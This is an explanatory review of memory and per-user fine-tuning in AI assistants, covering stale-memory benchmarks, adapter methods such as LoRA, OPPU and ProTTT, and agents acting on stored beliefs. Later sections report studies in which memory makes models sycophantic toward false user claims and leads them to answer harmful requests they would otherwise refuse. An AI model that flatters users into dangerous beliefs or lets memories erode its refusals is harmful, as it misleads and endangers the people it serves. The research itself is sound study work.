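| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
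|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| with A-Mem | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The newest of these models date from early 2026, and their successors may well do better. Gemini usually said that a belief was out of date when asked, but still went along with it most of the time when a question assumed it. People often build assumptions into their questions, so this is probably the failure that users would meet most often.

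Mem0 and A-Mem did no better overall than the same model without a memory framework. To find out why, Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing frameworks. When the question concerned the old belief, the 20 retrieved items included the newer statement 77.5 percent of the time. But the old statement came first in over 84 percent of cases, because the search favors similarity and a question about cycling is more similar to a remark about cycling than to one about a broken leg. Most of the failure occurred earlier, at consolidation. While LightMem was storing the new statement, its search often found the old one, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in the store with equal standing.

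CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, moves the decision to that step. When a new statement arrives, a language model looks through the old entries it might affect, including those about other areas of the user's life. It marks each one to be kept, archived as stale, replaced, or treated as unknown. At answer time the model relies only on active entries and rejects questions that assume an archived one. This raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and questions with false premises. CUPMEM did worse at applying changes to ordinary requests, such as planning a dinner after Ana's diet has changed. It scored 37.5 percent on these, well below the 63 percent that Gemini, a much stronger model, reached by reading the whole history.

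Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives there. A long visit to Arizona would also explain it. The same difficulty arises if Ana asks in August why her salmon came out dry, since she may have started eating fish or cooked it for her father. CUPMEM's "unknown" label seems right here, and so would a short question from the assistant. An assistant should also need stronger evidence to retire a memory when a mistake would do more harm, so it should be slower to forget Ana's allergy, which could put her in hospital, than to forget that she is vegetarian, which would spoil a dinner.

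### When the assistant acts on what it remembers

Ana can ignore a bad dinner suggestion, but she has less chance to reject a bad choice when an assistant uses its memory to act for her. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026, and extended them to the Plus plan worldwide on December 2. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations toward goals the user has set. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots learn what matters to the user and look for ways to help before she asks. A dot might watch for apartments that fit her budget and preferences, or notice that a television she bought has become cheaper and prepare a refund request for her to approve.

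An assistant relies on what it remembers about a user to decide how to act for them. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts a test by the journalist Casey Newton in which a dot, OpenAI's work-focused AI agent, turned down a radio appearance that clashed with Newton's schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. Other people received those messages, so a wrong memory could have misled them as well. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses. Since October, some users have also been able to text their dot, which can text first and has the same memory over text as in the app.

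A provider's income can depend on what its agent buys. Meta's agent, Muse, is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. The user's stored preferences would then affect which sales Meta earns money from.

OpenAI's main safeguard for spending is approval. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a wallet that lets users in the United States complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them. If a dot offers to reorder Ana's supplement, she'll see the product and the price. She may not see that the offer is based on the memory "Ana manages her blood pressure with a supplement", and she'll probably approve because she believes the same thing. More dangerously, a dot that looks after her prescriptions might act on that memory and stop reminding her to refill her tablets, without asking her to approve the change.

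## Per-user fine-tuning: how adapters are made and what they gain

The model receives everything in Ana's memory as text, which it has to process again with each request. Per-user fine-tuning instead stores what the system has learned about her in weights.

### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) describes separate fully fine-tuned copies as prohibitively expensive. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

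W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A is r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r. The rank r is small, often 8. The layer's input passes through W₀ as before. With r = 8, it also passes through A, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 8, and then through B, which turns the 8 back into 4,096. The layer adds the two results. The adapter can shift the layer's output in only eight independent directions, however long it is trained.

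The constant α sets the strength of the adapter's effect. In *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024), r was 8 and α was 32, so the product BA was multiplied by four.

Training usually starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes. The product BA is then zero, so Ana's model starts identical to everyone else's. Training on her data adjusts only A and B. Afterwards, a developer can add the adapter to W₀ permanently, and the model runs as fast as before. A provider with many users would more likely keep one shared W₀ and load Ana's A and B when she sends a request, which takes a little time.

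### What an adapter costs

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries, or 0.4 percent as many. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 4.2 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, Ana's adapter is 8.4 MB, about the size of a few photos. This is around 2,000 times the size of a 1,000-token text profile, which takes about 4 KB.

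Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, made the same calculation for FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. A full copy of the model takes 45 GB and a rank-8 adapter takes 55 MB, so a million users would need 45,000 TB of storage for full copies or 55 TB for adapters. Their experiments produced 37,560 adapters and used more than 10,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, or roughly 16 minutes per adapter.

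### One adapter per user

*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced One PEFT Per User (OPPU), the method that most later work builds on or tries to beat. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

OPPU trains a model for a task and for a person in separate stages. In the first stage, the developers train a LoRA adapter on a task, such as writing headlines, using data from people other than the target users. They then merge this adapter into the base model. In the second stage, they freeze the merged model, attach a new adapter and train it only on Ana's history. If her history consists of inputs and outputs, such as articles and the headlines she gave them, the adapter learns to produce her output from each input. If it is only text, such as old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next token.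 When answering Ana, the system loads her adapter, and it can also put retrieved records or a written profile in the prompt.

The tests used Llama-2-7B and seven tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from the records of real people. For each task, Tan and colleagues picked the 100 users with the longest histories. The table shows results for five of the tasks, with four retrieved records for systems that used retrieval. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with what the person wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1.

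| Task | Not personalized | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which paper an author cited | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Tagging movies | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Predicting a reviewer's rating (error in stars) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

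All four columns use a model that has already learned the task, so the gains come from information about the user. The adapter alone beat the unpersonalized model on all seven tasks, but did worse than four retrieved records on five of them. Using the adapter and retrieval together beat retrieval alone on all seven, though by a very small margin for headlines.

Adapters had a clearer advantage when the history contained nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 records least similar to each question. On the citation task, retrieving one of these records lowered accuracy from the unpersonalized model's 65.9 percent to 62.6 percent, while an adapter trained on them raised it to 68.3 percent. An irrelevant record in the prompt can mislead the model, whereas an adapter learns habits that run through the whole history. Ana's preference for short answers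 is one such habit, but her penicillin allergy may come up in only a single message.

### Text the user wrote and answers the user rated

OPPU trains on what people wrote. Developers can also train on what people thought of the model's answers, which teaches the model different things. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, count both as legitimate targets for personalization.

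Training on Ana's own messages makes the model write as she does. She wants this when it drafts her emails, but not when it answers her questions. Her messages include "The capsules do the job now", and next-token training makes the model more likely to produce that sentence. A memory could at least record the belief as hers, but the training objective has no way to mark a sentence as mistaken.

Training on ratings usually goes through a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A personalized reward model gives a score r_u(x, y) for user u. In the standard formula, the probability that the user prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

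P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ( r_u(x, y₁) − r_u(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. With one score for everybody, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out, opposite preferences cancel out and the two answers score about the same.

According to *One Adapts to Any* (2026), some developers personalize scores by feeding information about the user into a shared reward model, and others by giving each user a few separate parameters. A third approach is to train a shared starting point that can adapt to a new user from a few examples.

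A provider can then use the score in two ways. With best-of-N sampling, the assistant drafts several answers and delivers the one with the highest score, so its own weights don't change. With reinforcement learning, the provider uses the score to train the assistant further. Suppose Ana marks down every answer that warns her about her supplement. With best-of-N, she still gets the warning if every draft includes it, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the assistant to leave it out.

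Personal scores are also not very accurate yet. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of personalized answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stronger models used as judges, such as GPT-5.4, did about as well. This is partly because trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately and were rating answers meant for somebody else. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of answers in which one follows a list of the user's own criteria and the other violates it. Compared with older benchmarks, it better predicts how well a reward model will work in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

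### Cheaper ways to make an adapter

OPPU trains and stores a full adapter for each user. Its successors are designed to reduce either the training or the storage, and they learn mostly from what users wrote.

PLUME cuts storage. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, start from the observation that OPPU trains a shared task adapter and then leaves it alone, although users might simply need different mixtures of what it has learned. They put a small square matrix c_u for each user between the shared B and A:

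W_u = W₀ + s B c_u A + s′ b_u a_u

The factors s and s′ are scaling constants. At rank 64, c_u has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, whereas a separate rank-64 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 524,288. The last term is a private rank-4 adapter for whatever the shared part can't express. Li and colleagues also found that the layers of an OPPU adapter learn very similar things about a user, so a smaller version, PLUME-s, shares most of the private part across layers and keeps only a rank-1 correction in each.

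On Mistral-7B, OPPU at rank 64 used 168 million parameters per user, PLUME used 11.4 million, and PLUME-s used 3.7 million, about 2 percent of OPPU's total. Quality hardly changed. For writing abstracts, ROUGE-1 was 0.415 with OPPU, 0.417 with PLUME and 0.412 with PLUME-s. The saving is smaller compared with a low-rank adapter, since the rank-8 example above has only 4.2 million parameters, but Li and colleagues report that OPPU did much worse at low ranks in their tests. Training time barely improved, from 4 hours 53 minutes to 4 hours 42 minutes for PLUME-s.

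*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Profile-to-PEFT, which produces an adapter without a training run for each user. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The base model summarizes the user's history, and the system adds a few relevant records. An embedding model turns this text into a vector. The hypernetwork takes the vector, together with a code for each position in the model, and outputs the adapter matrices A and B for that position. To train the hypernetwork, the developers generate adapters for many users, check how well the model with each adapter predicts what that user did next, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error.

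Ana doesn't need to be one of those users. Her adapter takes 0.57 seconds to make, compared with 20.44 seconds for OPPU in the same tests. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, which the time saved on each adapter makes up for after roughly 1,450 users. Training on a wider variety of users improved the results, but adding more users of the same kinds hardly helped.

Google researchers have adapted the idea for phones. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory for everything it runs, which is enough to use a small language model but not to fine-tune it. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the phone's own model to turn examples of the user's writing into a vector. A small added network converts the vector into an adapter, so the examples never have to leave the phone. The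 method assumes that a new user resembles earlier ones, or a blend of them. For someone very unusual, Augenstein and colleagues expect that only actual fine-tuning would help much.

*Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) trains a table of about 65,000 numbers for each user and leaves the model's weights unchanged. At 16 bits per number, the table takes up 130 kilobytes. For each question, a shared network picks out the relevant parts of the table and turns them into soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the question. The same table therefore produces different prompts for a question about dinner and a question about antibiotics.

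On a benchmark of questions about users' preferences, using Qwen3-8B, this method got 48.2 percent right, compared with 44.5 percent for retrieval, 44.3 percent for a per-user LoRA and 53.3 percent for the full history in the prompt. It did especially well on questions about why a user's preferences had changed, scoring 80.8 percent against 64.9 for retrieval. It did badly on LoCoMo, which tests recall of facts from long conversations. There the trained table and LoRA both scored 33 percent, while retrieval scored 51 percent and the full conversation 71 percent. These results suggest that a provider could reasonably use trained weights for Ana's taste in explanations but should store her allergy as text.

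ProTTT makes training itself quick and repeatable. It uses test-time training, in which a system goes on training after release on the material it receives. Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROTTT*, split a user's history into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens and make one small update to her adapter φ for each chunk:

φ ← φ − η ∇L(chunk; φ)

Here L is the error in predicting the chunk's next tokens, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. When Ana has new conversations, the system continues from her current adapter without rereading the old ones.

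Predicting tokens teaches an adapter how someone writes, but not necessarily what to conclude about her. So the developers also tune the starting point of φ, which all users share. During development, they run the updates on many users, have each updated model write a profile of its user, compare that profile with a reference, and adjust the starting point to improve later profiles. Without this step, the same updates gave inconsistent results.

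Park and colleagues also measured side effects. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, an ordinary per-user LoRA lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.4 to 39.7 percent. It also made 74 percent of replies to everyday prompts run to the length limit. ProTTT's adapter has adjustable strength, and at three-quarters strength the model scored 45.7 percent on MMLU, with fewer than 1 percent of replies running to the limit.

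### Adapters against retrieval

Salemi and Zamani's comparison counts most heavily against adapters. They trained an adapter for each test user on seven LaMP datasets and compared the results with those from retrieving four records from the same user's history. On average, retrieval improved on the unpersonalized model by 14.92 percent, adapters by 1.07 percent, and the two together by 15.98 percent.

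Lack of data explains a good part of this. The average user had between 16 and 205 records, depending on the dataset. Sixteen tweets are only a few hundred tokens, while the adapter has millions of adjustable numbers. Training went over each user's records 50 times, and with so little text an adapter can learn the particular tweets without learning much about how the person writes. Retrieval avoids this problem because it needs only one relevant record in the prompt. Salemi and Zamani found that adapters tended to help more as a user's history grew, while retrieval tended to help less, presumably because the right record becomes harder to find.

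The training data also has to be the user's own writing. Paper titles were an exception to the trend, and the researchers examined 18 users whose scores on titles had dropped. In 17 cases, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in the profile, so the adapter was trained mostly on other people's writing.

The training task also mattered. For the citation dataset, the adapters learned to write an abstract from a title, but were tested on identifying which of two papers the author had cited. Their accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, the same as guessing, while retrieval reached 67 percent by putting the author's earlier titles in the prompt. OPPU got 68 percent from an adapter on a version of this task. Its model had learned to choose citations in the first stage, before training on the user's history, and its users had 318 records on average.

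The two studies conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers, because OPPU's developers chose the most active users and trained the model on the task first, whereas Salemi and Zamani used ordinary users and a general model. Tan and colleagues reran OPPU on Qwen2.5-7B with randomly chosen users for their hypernetwork study and got mixed results. OPPU cut the error in predicted ratings from 0.452 to 0.281 stars, the lowest of any method, but its tweet paraphrases were worse than the base model's. Averaged over the writing tasks, it tied with retrieval.

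Some of the gains credited to personalization come from learning the task. In the PLUME tests, headlines from the base model scored 0.131 on ROUGE-1, and adding retrieval raised that only to 0.147. An adapter shared by all users scored 0.219, and OPPU's per-user adapters scored 0.238. Most of OPPU's lead over retrieval therefore didn't require adapting to the individual.

The same doubt applies to Profile-to-PEFT. Park and colleagues tested it on a small model with and without information about the user, and its scores were nearly the same. Its developers' own checks are harder to interpret, because accuracy on classification tasks fell only from 58.1 to 57.0 percent with random profiles but to 53.5 percent, about the level of the base model, with shuffled profiles.

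Park and colleagues' main comparison covers adapters and prompts. In the persuasion test, a model must identify which arguments would change a given person's mind, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The last two columns give the share of correct answers when a model must recommend something that suits the user and when it must apply what it knows about her to a new situation.

| Method | Persuasion | Rating error (stars) | Recommendations | New situations |
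|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.466 | 2.10 | 27.3% | 8.8% |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.475 | 0.89 | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| Retrieval by keyword | 0.436 | 1.76 | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Per-user LoRA | 0.524 | 1.80 | 23.6% | 8.8% |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.570 | 1.22 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| ProTTT | 0.624 | 0.77 | 32.7% | 29.8% |

ProTTT scores highest in three columns, and retrieval scores highest by a wide margin in the fourth. Training an ordinary per-user LoRA brings little improvement, much as in Salemi and Zamani's study.

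The model's small size probably contributes to ProTTT's lead over prompts. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can't do much with 19,000 tokens of history, so it gains more from having that history moved into its weights. Augenstein and colleagues, who worked with models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, note that learning from examples in the prompt works well in large models but lags behind fine-tuning in small ones. Tests by Das and colleagues are an exception to this pattern, as per-user LoRA trailed the full history by 14 points on a 1.7-billion-parameter model but by only 9 points on an 8-billion one. None of these studies trained per-user weights for a model anywhere near the size of those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

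The choice of metric alone can reverse a ranking. Augenstein and colleagues compared generated adapters, individually trained adapters and examples in the prompt on product reviews, Reddit posts and paper titles. On ROUGE-1, generated adapters ranked first or nearly first throughout, and on the two longer tasks they improved results for more than three-quarters of users in almost every setup. Examples in the prompt ranked last on ROUGE-1 but first on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the words the user wrote. Neither metric measures whether a user like Ana would be glad to have the answer.

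That limitation applies to nearly all of this evidence. Guessing someone's star ratings or imitating their headlines is a fair test of whether weights can hold information about a person, but a weak test of alignment, since an assistant that predicted Ana perfectly would also predict that she'll stop taking her tablets. OPPU and Profile-to-PEFT also tested only one kind of task per user, while a real assistant would use the same adapter for recipes, emails and medical questions.

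### Whether assistants use it

There is little evidence about deployment. ChatGPT's documented memory works through text in the context. Google's Android platform for built-in language models already supports LoRA adapters, so some of the groundwork exists on phones. But Augenstein and colleagues, who work or worked at Google, still wrote in 2026 of "advancing hypernetwork-based personalization to production readiness". They first want more work on protecting the privacy of the real users whose data the hypernetwork would have to learn from. None of this shows that a large consumer assistant trains weights for each user in late 2026, though a company could do so without announcing it.

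Providers have practical reasons to hesitate to use per-user adapters. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of base weights, W₀, so a company that replaces its base model has to make every user's adapter again, while a text profile works with the new model at once. Providers also have to consider what someone could extract from the adapter's weights and whether the model keeps its safety behavior.

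If providers adopt adapters, they may well use them alongside memory. Augenstein and colleagues recommend generated adapters only for lasting traits, such as a person's usual tone, and would reserve the context for what the current request needs.

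## How context and memory change an assistant's judgment

Suppose Ana has asked her assistant only for vegetarian recipes and short answers. She later walks out of her father's birthday dinner because he ordered steak, and asks the assistant whether she was wrong to leave. Knowing that she is vegetarian may help it understand why the evening upset her. But if it judges her conduct more leniently than it would judge a stranger's, its standards have drifted in a way she didn't ask for.

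### Advice from an assistant that knows the user

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's queries in a single conversation. The students sent about 90 queries each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long.

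The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. They picked only cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking. An answer that doesn't suggest the user was at all at fault is therefore too agreeable, which Jain and colleagues call agreement sycophancy. GPT-4o graded the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

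The table shows how often each model was too agreeable with no context, and the estimated change in that rate, in percentage points from a regression, when the model was given a student's full conversation or a memory profile distilled from it.

| Model | No context | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
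| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it was based on. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile text. The researchers also used their own simple prompt to build the profiles, because they couldn't access the memory features of commercial assistants through the programming interface.

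Some of the increase in agreement had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic chats of the same length raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

Context affected political explanations differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained possible government policies with and without a student's conversation in the context, and the students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. Including the conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it had inferred nothing. It seems that almost any context can make a model more flattering, but the model has to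 know something about a person to slant an explanation toward her views. The slant is probably harder to notice than flattery, since a user normally sees only one version of the explanation.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Jain and colleagues could count every agreement with the user as a failure because people on the forum had already blamed the user. That doesn't work for ordinary conversations, where the user may be right. When Ana says she can't take amoxicillin because of her allergy, the assistant should agree, and a test that penalized agreement would favor an assistant that argues with everything.

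*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates something that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The study first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. A grading model then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The grading model's judgments matched those of the human majority on 92 percent of 299 examples.

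Suppose Ana writes, "The tablets make me dizzy, I'd rather take something natural, and the capsules do the same job, so I'm stopping the tablets." The dizziness is an experience the assistant can't check but has good reason to accept. Her liking for natural products is a preference the assistant can respect. The claim about the capsules is false and could put her in danger, so agreeing with it, however kindly, would be a failure. A good answer would take the dizziness seriously, tell her that the capsules don't replace the tablets, and suggest asking her doctor about a different medicine. A measure of overall agreeableness would give that answer a middling score.

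The researchers' test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each written for a particular synthetic user and meant to draw inappropriate agreement from a model. They ran it on 14 models under 13 conditions. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user made little difference.

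The effect was weaker in long contexts:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of the user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of science, math and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A user's conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Science, math and coding questions, no profile | −1.45 |

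The conversation without a profile had an effect even when it came from a different user. Unrelated technical text slightly reduced agreement in this study, whereas unrelated chats increased it in some of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. The two studies used different unrelated text and mostly different models, so it isn't clear what effect such text has in general.

On average, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points whether the consequences of the user's claim were serious or moderate. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent for those who seemed most open. An assistant is therefore less likely to tell Ana that she is wrong if she sounds certain.

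Training can also make a model sycophantic, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human ratings and found less pressure toward sycophancy than they expected from the usual account, in which raters teach models to flatter. Raters favored the more agreeable answer by only 1.5 to 10.6 points, and often where agreement was appropriate. The researchers also trained a small model with an AI judge, and judging rules that stressed values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rules that stressed the opposite. The matching profile had a larger effect, although the experiments differ too much for a strict ranking.

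### How a memory loses the correction

If Ana tells her assistant that a supplement can replace her tablets and the assistant explains why it can't, the memory made from that chat may include her belief but leave out the correction.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user voices a misconception, then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Their score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without context but gets wrong, in agreement with the user's misconception, when given the chat or memories extracted from it. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 scored 5.7 percent with the chat in context. With extracted memories, it scored 18.1 percent using Zep, 34.3 percent using MemOS and 41.2 percent using Mem0. The increase on science and medical questions was much smaller, from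 1.1 percent to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the moral questions rose from 1.6 percent with the chat to 40.2 percent with Mem0.

To find the cause, the researchers varied how the simulated assistant reacted to the misconception. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7 percent) or pushed back (42.1 percent), because Mem0 mostly records what users say. Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant pushed back. The rate changed most when the user conceded the point, falling to 6.9 percent with Mem0. With a system like Mem0, correcting Ana in March does little to improve the answers she gets in October unless she accepts the correction by saying something like "all right, I'll keep taking the tablets."

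Memories had just as strong an effect when the user had been right, leading models to correct 72 to 87 percent of their initial wrong answers to moral questions. The models seem to follow the memory whether it is right or wrong, which is useful if Ana is well informed.

A single wrong memory can also make answers to plain factual questions less accurate. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put one before each question, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. They point out that ordinary sycophancy responds to an opinion in the current conversation, whereas a stored opinion can keep coming back without the user mentioning it. If Ana asks in October whether to refill her prescription before a trip, the assistant might answer as if the supplement works, even though she didn't bring it up.

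### Positions that move as text accumulates

Ana might also argue for her supplement over many messages. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how far models change their positions as text builds up by asking for a model's view before and after a task. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety-related requests for ten rounds. Afterward, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent. GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent when the other model tried to persuade it with factual information.

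The pressure in these tests came from another model's arguments, not from stored user memories, so 54.7 percent does not estimate the effect of a memory feature. The researchers also chose safety questions on which the models already disagreed, which left plenty of room for change. They counted every change of position, including any that a good argument justified. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' standard, a change is sycophantic only if the model gave in to a bad argument.

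Reading had a smaller effect than debate. After reading long political texts, six models changed between 6.7 and 27.2 percent of their positions, with Grok 4 changing the most. When the models searched for material themselves, the range was 1.7 to 10.8 percent. The researchers also gave models tools and checked which position their choices implied. During persuasion, the models' stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while these choices kept changing as the conversation got longer. Asking an assistant that acts on Ana's behalf for its opinion may therefore not reveal how much its behavior has changed.

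An assistant also has to tell when the user has changed her mind. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests this with 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which users sometimes revise a belief because of new evidence. Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to estimate the user's current beliefs. Retrieving five earlier sessions improved their tracking of real revisions, from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-4o on a scale where 1 is perfect, but barely changed their scores for resisting drift. Myakala and colleagues conclude that a model with access to a user's past beliefs may still nudge her away from them.

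Their experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The sessions were written in advance and the models only estimated beliefs, so no model had a chance to nudge anybody. The drift score is also hard to interpret. In simplified form, the printed formula is

drift score = 1 − average of cos(Δb̂, Δb)

where Δb is the change in the user's belief and Δb̂ is the change that the model estimates. The average covers sessions without new evidence, in which the user's belief should stay the same. Δb is then zero, and a small constant in the full formula makes the cosine term zero too, so the score is 1 whatever the model estimates. The published scores lie between 0.57 and 0.81, which the formula can't produce unless the recorded beliefs moved after all.

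A second, more informative measure in *BeliefShift* is the share of sessions with new evidence in which a model revised its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B 0.19. A model with a low score might infer that Ana has given up her tablets because she complained about them once.

### When harmless memories excuse a harmful request

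Memories can also weaken an assistant's refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure called intent legitimation, in which a model infers from true and harmless memories that the user must have a good reason for a harmful request, and helps with something it would otherwise refuse. For instance, after months of ordinary questions about Ana's prescriptions, an assistant might see a request for help getting a medicine improperly as part of her routine care. This can happen without an attacker, though someone could also plant such memories on purpose.

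The researchers' benchmark, PS-Bench, gives harmful requests from existing safety tests to agents that each remember one of ten simulated users. Each agent retrieves three memories per request. A comparison agent gets the same prompt without information about the user. An automated judge counts an answer as harmful if it accepts the request and gives usable details. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for five models and five memory frameworks.

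| Model | No memory | LD-Agent | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 28.7 |

Memory raised the rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations. The relative increase ranged from 15.8 percent (GPT-4o-mini with Mem0) to 243.7 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2 with LD-Agent, where the rate rose from 9.0 to 30.9 percent). None of these models is current, so the absolute rates may be out of date.

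When the researchers added harmless conversations about one theme, such as money worries, to the assistant's memory, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. Rephrasing requests to sound like the particular user raised the rates further, but it made little difference without memory. In that test, the largest increase was for a simulated user who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. This is only one simulated person, but it would be a serious problem if assistants were least careful with the people who rely on them most.

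Guo and colleagues also found that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful requests toward that of harmless ones, which is consistent with the idea that the model misreads the user's intent. They tested this on only one small model with one framework.

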